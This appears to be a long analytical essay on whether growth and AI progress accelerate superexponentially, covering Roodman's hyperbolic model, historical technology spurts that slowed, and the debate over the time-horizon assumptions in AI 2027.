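One problem is that nobody counted the world's population or measured its output in ancient times. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. He uses uncertainty ranges of plus or minus 25% for population in 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

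Whether population growth appears to have accelerated before the industrial revolution can depend on one uncertain estimate, the population in the year 1. In Kremer's table, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 610 million in 1700. If population had grown at the same rate before the year 1 as it did from then to 1700, it would have risen about 1,800-fold in the first ten thousand years. It rose only about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up. But Johansen and Sornette put the population two thousand years ago at about 300 million. With that figure, the later growth rate implies a 65-fold rise before the year 1, and the actual rise was 75-fold, so the estimates no longer show acceleration.

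To test how sensitive his results were to bad data, Roodman raised or lowered all the figures together, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This is reassuring about errors that all go the same way, but less so about an error in one important estimate, such as the population in the year 1.

When Garfinkel fitted a growth equation to only the population data up to 1700, the plausible range for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero. He suggested an alternative in which foragers, farmers and industrial societies each had their own typical growth rate, with a transition between one and the next. Settled farmers could accumulate tools, animals and cleared land in a way that nomads couldn't. Industrial societies added fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Garfinkel claimed only that this account was at least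 about as plausible as the hyperbola.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing the wrong value of $B$, because a singularity requires only that $B$ be greater than 0, not that it equal 1. Roodman's own estimate for output was 0.55. Evidence against $B = 1$ therefore counts against one particular speed of acceleration, but growth could still accelerate at a different speed.

This is mathematically correct, and Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 includes many positive values of the exponent. But it also includes zero, so much of the evidence that $B$ is positive must come from the industrial revolution. That may have been a single large step, like the change from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and the run of high results from 1820 to 1913 in his test also suggests this.

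He doubts, however, that episodic growth makes the future any less extreme. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of exponential regimes, each much faster than the last. Extending the pattern, he suggested that the world economy would double in a matter of days in the next regime. If ever-faster regimes kept arriving, they would still produce a singularity. But this argument extrapolates from a handful of transitions, with no theory of when the next one should come.

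The two accounts differ most over periods of a few decades. If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate should rise noticeably with every doubling of output. If history is a series of regimes, the growth rate can stay roughly constant for a long time and then change for reasons not visible in earlier data. The decades since 1960 fit the regime account better, but growth could also have been hyperbolic until then and stopped being so because of the demographic transition.

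### Replacing the missing link

Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended too. In Kremer's table, world population was slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200, and then grew faster than ever. But the Mongol conquests and the Black Death caused that pause by killing enormous numbers of people. They didn't change how the survivors responded to higher incomes, so the loop could start again. The present slowdown comes from a change in that response, and it won't end simply because time passes.

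Growth could accelerate again if output had some other way of producing inventors. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of Davidson's report, describes one. If machines could do almost everything that workers do, including research, more output would pay for more machines, which would produce still more output, and growth would no longer depend on birth rates. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky judges the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with the original loop through population.

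The demographic transition is no argument against this possibility, because it broke the link from output to population growth, which a loop running through machines wouldn't need. But forecasters can't use the old curve to predict when such a loop would start or how fast it would run. Roodman's date of 2047 reflects how quickly human societies turned output into people and people into ideas. A machine loop would have its own values of $s$ and $B$, and would begin only once machines could replace enough human workers. Estimating these values and the start date requires evidence about the machines, which twelve thousand years of economic history can't provide.

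## Accelerations that reverted

World population growth sped up over nearly two thousand years and then slowed within a few decades. In many technologies, progress sped up for just a year or a decade and then slowed again. These shorter episodes are a closer comparison for the disputed AI forecasts, because people had to decide early, with little data, whether to assume the new rate would continue.

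### Eleven fast years for hard disks

Areal density is the number of bits that fit on a square inch of a hard disk's surface. IBM's first drive, in 1956, held 2,000 bits per square inch. According to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*, density grew by about 50% a year until 1971 and by about 25% a year for the next twenty years. Manufacturers then adopted magnetoresistive read heads, which can detect much smaller bits because their electrical resistance changes with the magnetic field, and growth rose to about 60% a year. Still more sensitive heads and new disk coatings followed. *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003) reports that density was doubling every year by then.

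Grochowski and Halem did not extrapolate that rate. They wrote that it must surely slow, although they also noted that engineers had broken every limit anyone had predicted for magnetic recording. Lantz (2024), in *The Future of Tape*, gives the growth rates of IBM's industry data for each period:

| Period | Annual growth in disk density |
|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | 55% |
| 1998–2002 | 108% |
| 2003–2009 | 39% |
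| 2009–2018 | 7.6% |
| 2018–2023 | 2.6% |

Extending the 108% rate from 2003 to 2009 would have given a forecast of 81-fold growth. Actual growth was about 7-fold. The old 25% rate would have given a forecast of nearly 4-fold, which is too low but much closer.

Physical limits ended the period of fast growth. A disk stores each bit in a cluster of magnetic grains, and smaller bits need smaller grains to keep the signal clean. But heat can reverse the magnetization of a grain that is too small. A magnetically harder material resists the heat but needs a stronger field to write on it, and write heads had reached the strongest field that known materials could produce. Manufacturers responded by putting more disks into each drive, which raises capacity but not density.

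The best-known forecaster of the period was Mark Kryder, chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate. The 2005 Scientific American article *Kryder's Law* described a thousandfold gain in fifteen years, and its title became the name of the trend. Kryder himself forecast slower growth. He expected density to rise from 110 gigabits per square inch to 400 or 500 within four years and to a terabit in about six, a rate of a little over 40% a year. The first forecast held up. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017) gives a density of 530 gigabits per square inch for 2009. But density took nine years to reach a terabit, about three more than Kryder expected.

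In 2009 Kryder and a doctoral student, Chang Soo Kim, calculated that if disks kept improving at their current pace, a small two-disk drive in 2020 would hold more than 14 terabytes, or 7 per disk, and cost about $40, as reported in *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (Zyga, 2009). The drives that Seagate (2026) announced in March 2026, which use a laser to heat the disk while writing, hold a little over 4 terabytes per disk, and those disks are larger. Kryder had sensibly ignored the fastest years, but the projection was still far too high because growth soon fell well below even its rate before 1991.

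Slowdowns are also easy to misread, as disk prices show. According to Fontana and colleagues' figures, the price of a gigabyte fell by 39% a year from 2008 to 2010 and then stayed at 10 cents until 2012. Floods in Thailand had destroyed disk factories in October 2011, and Rieber blamed them for the interruption, "at least for now". But the price fell by only about 21% a year from 2012 to 2016, so although the floods were a real one-off cause, there was also a lasting slowdown.

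### Cheaper chips and thinner margins

A broad index of quality-adjusted US semiconductor prices fell by 22.5% a year from 1975 to 1994, roughly 45% a year from 1994 to 2001, and 28% a year from 2001 to 2004. Microprocessor prices alone fell by 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, then by 63% and 40% a year in the two later periods. Statistical tests that don't assume the dates of breaks in advance find clear breaks in microprocessor prices in 1994 and 2001, so these changes are more than noise.

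The economist Dale Jorgenson (2001) traced the acceleration to competition, which had led chipmakers to shorten the time between product generations from three years to two. He noted that people expected chip prices to keep falling for at least another decade, but warned that the recent acceleration might be temporary. A speaker at a symposium reported in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) thought the 60% annual fall in memory prices between 1995 and 1999 was so anomalous that it would probably not last.

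Semiconductor prices did fall faster after 1995, but that doesn't by itself show that the technology improved faster. A price can fall because a chip costs less to make or because its maker accepts a smaller profit, and a margin can only shrink so far. *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002) uses industry data to show that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially during the 1990s. For memory chips, a swing in profit margins accounts for most of the speed-up after 1995. For microprocessors, design improvements that transistor counts miss probably mattered more.

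After 2001, margins recovered and price declines slowed. But chipmakers kept introducing a new generation every two years, and Intel's production cost per transistor on its leading chips fell by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no sign of a break in 2001. The acceleration in price declines therefore reverted, while the faster shrinking of circuits lasted.

The official index also distorted the trend after the mid-2000s, when it showed chip prices hardly falling. According to the World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015), a summary of work by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, the index's method no longer suited microprocessors. It compared the price of the same chip from one period to the next, so it missed nearly all of the improvement when a manufacturer held each chip's price steady and brought out a much better one at a similar price.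 Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) had already presented evidence that the technology was still advancing rapidly. CPU progress per dollar did slow after 2005, as the longer computing record shows, but by much less than the official prices implied.

### A single switch in DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute recorded what its sequencing centres spent to read a human-sized genome. The cost fell about 35% a year, from $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007. It then dropped to $343,000 in a year and to $7,700 by October 2011, an average fall of 82% a year over the four years. After that the decline slowed to an average of about 22% a year, less than the rate before October 2007, and the cost was $525 in May 2022.

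Until 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, which reads DNA fragments in small batches. From January 2008 the institute's figures covered new machines that read millions of fragments at once. These had been on sale since 2005, so the sudden drop in the chart partly reflects when the centres switched, and the best available technology had improved more gradually. The new machines also produced shorter fragments, so the institute assumed that centres would read each genome about thirty times over instead of six. The cost per letter of DNA therefore fell about five times further than the cost per genome.

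The switch from one method to the other could happen only once, and afterwards costs depended on refining the new machines, most of which came from one company, Illumina. The later decline included a roughly threefold drop within a few months in 2015, when the figures began to reflect a new Illumina model.

In October 2008, one year into the fast spell, a forecaster who extended the past year's rate for three years would have predicted a further 9,100-fold fall in cost. Extending the rate from before 2007 would have predicted a 3.6-fold fall. The cost actually fell 44-fold. The old rate was too slow by a factor of 12 and the new one too fast by a factor of 200, even though the fast spell continued for all three years. Most of the gain from switching methods comes at the beginning, so the first year's rate is too high even for the rest of the spell.

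Lincoln Stein, a bioinformatics researcher, made a more careful extrapolation in *The Case for Cloud Computing in Genome Informatics* (2010). He estimated that the amount of DNA a dollar could sequence had doubled every 19 months before the new machines and every 5 months since. Disk storage per dollar had doubled every 14 months. If these trends continued, sequencing a letter of DNA would soon cost less than storing it. Sequencing still costs more, because both trends slowed, especially sequencing.

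### Internet traffic and the hundred days

In the late 1990s, many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The claim came largely from the telecoms company WorldCom, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report. Telecoms companies used such figures to justify laying enormous amounts of optical fibre.

In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) and later papers, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked the claim and found that it had been roughly true, but only in 1995 and 1996. They estimated that monthly traffic on US backbones, the network's main long-distance links, doubled every year from 1 terabyte at the end of 1990 to 16 at the end of 1994. It then doubled about every 110 days, reaching about 1,500 terabytes by the end of 1996. By the end of 2000 it was between 20,000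 and 35,000 terabytes, so it had gone back to doubling about once a year. Traffic grew between 13-fold and 23-fold over those last four years, whereas doubling every 100 days would have made it grow 25,000-fold.

In 1995 and 1996 the public joined the internet, as web browsers made it usable without technical training and the big online services connected their millions of subscribers to it. A network used mainly by universities can grow enormously when everyone else joins, but later arrivals add proportionally less because the network is already large. Part of the jump may also be a measurement artefact. The figures up to 1994 come from NSFNET, a publicly funded backbone. By then it was beginning to hand over its traffic to commercial networks, whose traffic was much harder to count.

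People went on believing the 100-day figure for years after it had stopped being true because hardly anyone outside the network companies could see the traffic. Capacity was also growing quickly, and it is easy to mistake a network's capacity for the traffic it carries.

### Two slowdowns in AI compute

*AI and Compute* (Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, OpenAI, 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown nearly twelvefold a year. Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. The largest training run on their chart was for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. If the trend had continued, the largest run by July 2025 would have used about 170 million times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. xAI's Grok 4, which was released that month and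 whose training run was for a time the largest known to Epoch AI, used about 3,000 times as much.

Much of that gap comes from OpenAI's estimate rather than from a slowdown. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months across more than a hundred systems from 2010 to 2022, which includes the whole period OpenAI studied. They treated AlphaGo Zero, the end point of OpenAI's steep trend line, as an outlier. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range from fourfold to sixfold, or a doubling about every five months. The typical growth rate hardly changed, and it was never as fast as a 3.4-month doubling time implied.

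The second case is a real surge in the supply of AI chips. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI connects the surge with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's then-new H100 chip. The nearest figure for earlier years is Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That average includes the surge, so earlier growth was probably slower.

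According to Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates, the computing power of Nvidia's quarterly sales rose 5.8-fold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023. The number of chips rose 2.7-fold, and the average chip became 2.2 times as powerful as buyers moved from the older A100 to the H100. The H100 supplied 42% of the new computing power at the start of that period, and it and its close variants supplied 98% by the end, so the switch could add almost no further growth.

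An earlier estimate from the same data was that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but this combined the surge with the slower growth that followed. Over three years, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies capacity by 36, compared with 16 for 2.5-fold growth. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

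### Slower growth from a higher level

The table below shows the factor by which each measure improved per year. The last column shows how far ahead each series was, at a later date, of where it would have been if the rate from before the fast spell had continued. The table omits OpenAI's 3.4-month figure because it was mostly an overestimate.

| Series | Before | Fast spell | After | Lead over the old trend |
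|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk density | 1.25 | 1.55, then 2.1 (1991–2002) | 1.39, then 1.08 and 1.03 | 8-fold in 2023 |
| Chip prices | 1.3 | 1.8 (1994–2001) | 1.4 | 14-fold in 2004 |
| Cost of a genome | 1.5 | 5.5 (2007–2011) | 1.3 | 27-fold in 2022 |
| Internet traffic | 2 | 10 (1995–1996) | About 2 | 19- to 34-fold in 2000 |
| AI chip sales | At most about 2.3 | 6 (2023) | 2.5 | At least 2.6-fold at the end of 2023 |

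In every case the growth rate fell back but the gains remained. Nobody returned to Sanger sequencing or to the disk heads of the 1980s. Farmer and Lafond's model, in which shocks are permanent, describes this well. A forecaster who ignored the spurt and extrapolated the earlier trend would have been wrong by a factor of 8 to 34 in four of the five cases.

Fewer accelerations in the table reverted than you would expect from the stories, if reverting means returning to the old growth rate or a slower one. Sequencing and internet traffic reverted almost at once. Disk density grew faster than its old rate of 25% until 2009, eighteen years after the acceleration began. Chip prices were still falling slightly faster in 2004 than before 1994, and AI chip sales may well be growing faster than they did before 2023.

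### Why the fast spells ended

A one-off switch of technology explains the acceleration in sequencing and about half of the surge in AI chips. The difference between the old method and the new one limits the total effect of such a switch, and how much of that effect is still to come depends on how much old equipment remains to be replaced. People can often find this out at the time. In late 2023, for example, anyone with the sales figures could have seen that the H100 had already taken over.

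Growth from a small base explains most of the internet's two fast years and some of the early growth in AI training compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition program at the start of OpenAI's trend, was trained on two consumer graphics cards in 2012. Going from two chips to two hundred requires only a willing employer, but the same hundredfold increase from a hundred thousand chips requires power stations. The share of potential users or budget already taken up roughly indicates how long such growth can continue, though people tend to misjudge the potential.

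Spending accounts for the other half of the surge in AI chips, the 2.7-fold rise in the number Nvidia sold. Budgets can jump when buyers change their minds about a technology, as they did after ChatGPT, but they can't keep growing at that rate for long without matching revenue. This cause is less clearly temporary than a switch of technology, because spending kept rising quickly from its new level after the brief jump in the growth rate.

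Chip prices and OpenAI's estimate show how measurement can affect an apparent trend. Prices reflected profit margins as well as technology, and OpenAI's trend depended heavily on one unusual system. The choice between two reasonable measures can matter just as much. Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Either measure could suit some purpose, but switching from one to the other halfway through a series would create a false acceleration.

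Hard disks fit none of these descriptions very well. Each new read head was a switch of technology, but engineers made several switches in a row, and the faster growth lasted eleven years, until they ran into a physical limit. In 1992 an observer might reasonably have called the magnetoresistive head a one-off improvement and expected growth to go back to 25% a year. By 2002 that forecast would have been too low by a factor of nearly 30. Even when an observer correctly identifies the first cause of an acceleration, a second can arrive before the first is exhausted.

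### Accelerations that lasted

This section includes these five series because they sped up and then slowed down. They would look the same whether 20% or 80% of accelerations reverted, so they provide no evidence about the rate of reversion (a Bayes factor of 1). Estimating that rate also requires looking for accelerations that continued.

Accelerations that did not revert aren't hard to find. According to Sevilla and colleagues, AI training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010. For more than fifteen years since then, it has doubled about every six months. A forecast made in 2013 that assumed a return to the 20-month doubling time would have underestimated the compute of 2023 by a factor of about 16,000. The acceleration was partly due to growth from a small base, which stopped speeding up internet traffic within two years, but in AI, investors repeatedly raised the budget.

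The long computing record contains other accelerations. The cost of computing fell by 0.6% a year before electronic machines replaced mechanical ones in the 1940s, and it never returned to that rate. The acceleration around 1985 lasted about twenty years. Chip generations became shorter in the 1990s, which helped prices fall faster, and they remained shorter after the fast price declines ended.

People remember reversals better than accelerations that lasted. A failed extrapolation makes a good story, especially when companies lost fortunes on it, whereas an acceleration that continues soon becomes the normal rate. Few people now describe the six-month doubling of training compute as a departure from a 20-month trend. The opposite bias also exists, because accelerations are often counted as lasting only because they haven't ended yet. Under the spending plans discussed earlier, growth in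 OpenAI's compute would slow from about 2028.

Trends that never accelerated are missing from both lists. On Lantz's figures, the density of magnetic tape, a close relative of the hard disk, grew by a steady 34% a year from 1994 to 2018. It didn't speed up in the 1990s or stall afterwards, since its bits are still so large that tape is far from the limit that stopped disks. Steady trends like this attract little attention, but a fair sample of technologies would contain many of them.

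### Counting both kinds

No study seems to have identified every acceleration in a sample of technology trends and counted how many lasted. The nearest attempt is *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), in which the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It counts a discontinuity as large if a single event advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly and robustly passed this test, including the first nuclear weapons, which passed it for explosive power per kilogram.

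AI Impacts' fuller tally, *Discontinuous progress investigation*, covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, a jump of ten years' progress or more, and 15 had a large one. The researchers say they mostly investigated cases that looked likely to be discontinuous, so 20 out of 38 is almost certainly too high for technology in general. Even with this selection, nearly half the trends had no substantial discontinuity.

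These counts record jumps in level rather than changes in growth rate, so they treat a trend that jumps and then returns to its old growth rate the same as one that jumps and keeps growing faster. The collection contains both kinds. For example, AI Impacts found one jump in the brightness of artificial light worth about a thousand years of earlier progress, and average annual growth also increased. One could therefore count reversions using the underlying data, at least for trends with enough points after the jump, although the original selection would still bias the result.

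The evidence doesn't support any particular rate of reversion, because the estimate depends heavily on which cases are counted. The five fast spells in the table lasted about 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 years. Five endings in 25 years is a 20% chance of ending in any one year, which gives a new fast spell an almost even chance of ending within three years. Adding two accelerations from the other list, training compute (16 years old and still going) and the faster fall in computing costs from 1985 to about 2005, makes six endings in 61 years, or about 10% a year. The chance of ending within three years then drops to 27%. A few more cases from either list could change the annual rate by as much again.

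It does support a few weaker judgements. Accelerations have reverted often enough, including some that were large and well measured, that a year or two of faster growth doesn't justify a long forecast at the new rate. They have also lasted often enough that a forecaster can't assume a return to the old rate within three years. It is also unsafe to assume that the fastest growth ends soonest. Annual improvement of fivefold or more ended within four years in three cases (genomes, internet traffic and AI chip sales), but in a fourth, training compute, growth of four- or fivefold a year has lasted a decade and a half.

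None of the five fast spells is a good precedent for doubling times that keep shrinking. Disk density comes closest, because its growth rose from 25% a year to about 55% and then to 108%. Anyone who then expected a third increase would have made the worst forecast of all, since the next rate was 39%. These cases leave open whether growth will return to the old constant rate or settle at a new one. For the speed-up in AI capabilities that came with reasoning models, the answer depends on how much of the gain came from a switch that developers have already completed.

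## Causal arguments that AI progress must accelerate

Few historical trends kept accelerating for long, so anyone who expects AI's doubling times to keep shrinking needs a reason specific to AI. Forecasters have offered three. AI may speed up the research that improves AI. Very long tasks may require few skills beyond those needed for shorter ones. And a system that beat people at everything would have no limit on the length of tasks it could do, so its time horizon would have to become infinite at some point.

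### When feedback outruns diminishing returns

Let $A$ be software efficiency, the capability that developers get from a given amount of computation. As with technology in Jones's equation, each further percentage gain probably takes more research than the last:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = g\,\frac{R}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here $R$ is research effort, $g$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta}$ times as much research as the one before. As long as people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire.

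Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research, so $R$ is proportional to $A$ and

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{1-\beta}$$

This is the growth-rate family with $B = 1-\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but the AI researchers do twice as much per month, so the doubling takes 29% less time. If $\beta$ is 1.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. The loop accelerates progress despite diminishing returns only if $\beta$ is below 1. Forecasters usually write this condition as $r > 1$, where $r = 1/\beta$ is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done doubles.

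If $\beta$ is exactly 1, progress is only exponential even if machines improve themselves without human help. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this argument in 2018 against the idea of a singularity in machine intelligence. A system that improves in proportion to its own ability grows exponentially, so self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee faster-than-exponential growth. Felten was right about this, but his argument leaves open whether $\beta$ is above or below 1.

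Diminishing returns also limit what AI can do as an assistant. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains a mistake about this in the first model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. That model implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. With diminishing returns, the growth rate doubles at first and then falls back towards its old value, because in the long run it depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its size. AI assistance therefore has to keep improving to hold progress above the old rate.

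Researchers also need chips for experiments, and adding AI researchers doesn't increase the number of chips. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research effort with a fixed stock of chips rises only with the square root of labour, so acceleration requires $r > 2$. The table shows how much longer or shorter each doubling is than the last, for the two values of $r$ in AI 2027's model of what follows full automation and for $r = 1$.

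| $r$ | Only labour matters | Labour and experiment compute matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 36% shorter | 9% shorter |
| 1.56 | 22% shorter | 10% longer |
| 1 | No change | 41% longer |

The limit is even tighter if thinking can't replace experiments at all. If half the time needed for an advance is spent waiting for results, infinitely fast researchers could at most double the pace.

AI could partly escape this limit by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project calls skill at choosing and interpreting experiments "research taste" and expects it to drive any explosion in capabilities. The group tested whether improvements in taste alone, after full automation and with no extra chips or better coding, would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the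 last in the median case, though doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. So in December 2025, even a group known for forecasting an explosion thought this loop would probably not accelerate by itself. But companies would keep buying chips, and progress could be very fast even if doublings didn't get shorter.

Evidence that AI already helps researchers doesn't settle the value of $r$. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's recent estimate of faster progress at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute.

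### Fewer new skills for longer tasks

Lifland's other main reason for expecting time horizons to grow superexponentially doesn't require AI to do research. People manage a long project by dividing it into parts, attempting one, and going back to the plan when something fails, and they handle each part the same way. This takes planning, a sense of which directions look promising, and a habit of noticing mistakes. Success on short tasks depends more on specialised knowledge.

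Doubling task length from one minute to two requires many separate pieces of knowledge, while doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires more of the same planning and checking. Lifland expects the later doublings to take less additional compute because these "meta-skills" carry over between projects.

Hilton doubts that any such skill works at every length. He thinks a project of ten million person-years may well be harder than ten projects of a million person-years each, because someone has to combine ten very intricate results. He also draws an analogy with chess, where the same reasoning implies that a program that has mastered general skills such as tactics should need fewer new skills to go from an Elo rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500. Chess ratings haven't accelerated in that way.

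Lifland replied that the analogy uses the wrong part of the chess rating scale. A rating of 3400 is far above any human's and may be close to the limit of how well anyone can play. He thinks a system that can do a task that would take a top human a million years is roughly at top human level, and one that can do a ten-million-year task is only very slightly better. He would compare that step to going from 2799.99 to 2799.991, and the step from one-hour to ten-hour tasks to a gain of about 100 points.

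If Lifland is right, a rapid rise in time horizon reflects a smaller gain in ability than it appears to. A rise from one million years to ten million, for example, would reflect almost no gain. The argument matters for forecasts only if doublings start to get easier at lengths that AI will reach soon. Lifland's intuition is that this happens somewhere between weeks and months. He once estimated the relative difficulty of doublings at different lengths without checking what his estimates implied for the model, and they implied that its curve accelerates too much at short horizons.

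A meta-skill such as error correction could make time horizons grow faster. Ord has modelled a long task as a string of short ones with a constant risk of failure. Under this model, an AI system that makes a fatal error about once every ten hours of human-equivalent work has a time horizon of about 7 hours. If it learns to catch and repair half of those errors, the horizon doubles to 14 hours, and if it learns to repair 90%, the horizon rises to 69 hours.

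If the share of errors the AI catches rises from 50% by ten percentage points a year, its horizon goes from 14 hours to 17, 23, 35 and 69, and then to infinity. If the share it misses halves every year instead, the horizon doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Better error correction therefore produces superexponential growth only if the error rate falls towards zero fast enough, and we can't tell whether it will from the existence of a general skill.

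titotal, the pseudonymous physicist who wrote the 2025 critique of AI 2027, thinks the argument may even point the wrong way for language models. They learn from huge numbers of examples, and the internet holds far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. An amateur might manage a one-week programming job by following instructions and copying code, while a one-year job usually needs somebody with experience.

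Mathematics provides some evidence for Lifland's side. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, observed that the time a mathematician would need for the problems AI could solve had grown roughly tenfold a year, from five seconds to about 100 minutes. On that trend, he expected AI to solve problems that take about 15 hours in 2026 and a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, perhaps in 2028. AI solved one well before then. This case made Hilton less sure of his argument for exponential horizons. But one famous success may follow many failed attempts, so it doesn't establish a time horizon. Computers can also check proofs automatically, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics than on most long projects.

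### A system with no longest task

The third argument assumes that developers will eventually build an AI system that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite time horizon, in the sense that there is no task length beyond which a customer should hire a person instead. An exponential trend doesn't reach infinity at any finite date, so the trend must become superexponential before such a system exists. Kwa and colleagues made the same point when they introduced the time-horizon series, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, relies on it in a footnote to the AI Futures Project's account of its model.

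The argument depends on comparing the system with people, whereas METR's published horizons use a fixed success rate. AI 2027's documentation noted this difficulty. Human success rates also fall on longer tasks, so a system could beat people at every task length and still succeed less than 50% of the time on long enough tasks.

Hilton objected that an infinite time horizon would require perfect reliability. A system that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks must do worse on ten-million-year tasks, even if each consists of ten one-million-year tasks in a row. In that case, its success rate would be about 90% on ten-million-year tasks and would fall to 50% at about 69 million years, so its time horizon would be very long but finite.

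Lifland called this his main consideration against a finite-time singularity. He still found it hard to believe that an AI at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at some task length. He suggested that such an AI might look unreliable on very long tasks partly because some of them contain errors or ambiguities that nobody could overcome. He thought its horizon would probably be infinite on a test without such flaws.

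He and his colleagues also considered human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. If a programmer has a 2% chance of finishing a task within the time allowed, a sped-up one could make 100 attempts in that time and would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The success rate would stay above 80% however long the task is, provided that the attempts are independent, the programmer can recognise a success, and each attempt's chance of success doesn't fall below about 1.6% as tasks get longer. Hilton's objection calls the last condition into question.

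Even if Lifland is right about the end point, that is almost no evidence about the path to it. Time horizons could double at a constant rate until they reach several years and then suddenly jump, or they could already have begun to accelerate. Kokotajlo accepts that a late jump is possible, but argues that someone who doesn't know when it will come should raise its probability smoothly over time. That is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about the date, but it doesn't show that each doubling from today will take 10% less time than the last.

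### The 10% rule in AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. Its timelines model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineers at an AI company do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model's simpler version extended METR's series of time horizons at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes with a doubling time of about 4.5 months.

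Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of 40% to 45% to their rule of doublings that shrink by 10%, slightly more to a constant doubling time, and 10% to doublings that lengthen. They disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months and Lifland's was ten years. This is how long each estimate would take to reach, before counting any speed-up from AI doing research:

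| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference adds more than two years to the forecast with a constant doubling time, but only eight months with a shrinking one. The 10% rule thus made the forecast date earlier and much less sensitive to the abilities required of a superhuman coder.

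titotal's central complaint was that such an influential curve had so little behind it. The model drew most of its settings from a range of possible values but fixed the 10% figure. One of the supporting arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it really was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that the trend had sped up since 2024, which is equally consistent with a new constant rate or a temporary spurt. The infinite-horizon argument was the only one that called for a curve with a singularity, and the documentation itself was unsure of it.

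In a later comment, titotal asked what would improve so fast near the end of the curve. With the model's central settings, the 80% horizon rises from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Developers can't add much computing power or data in that time, and the model includes AI's help with research as a separate factor. A defender of meta-skills can answer that this increase requires almost no added ability. That answer is consistent, but it makes the last part of the curve impossible to check, since nobody can test an AI system on a 1,000-year task.

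The model also multiplied the pace of research as AI improved, in both the "exponential" and superexponential curves. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2022 had been far slower than its human researchers alone could explain. The model's developers traced this to a coding error that exaggerated how much AI systems between today's and a superhuman coder would speed up research. Halfway between the two, the code used a 3.1-fold speedup instead of the 1.9-fold Lifland had intended. Fixing the error delayed the median forecast by nine months.

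The authors paid titotal $500 and corrected several other problems that he and another critic had found. The changes, along with a few improvements the authors came up with themselves, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

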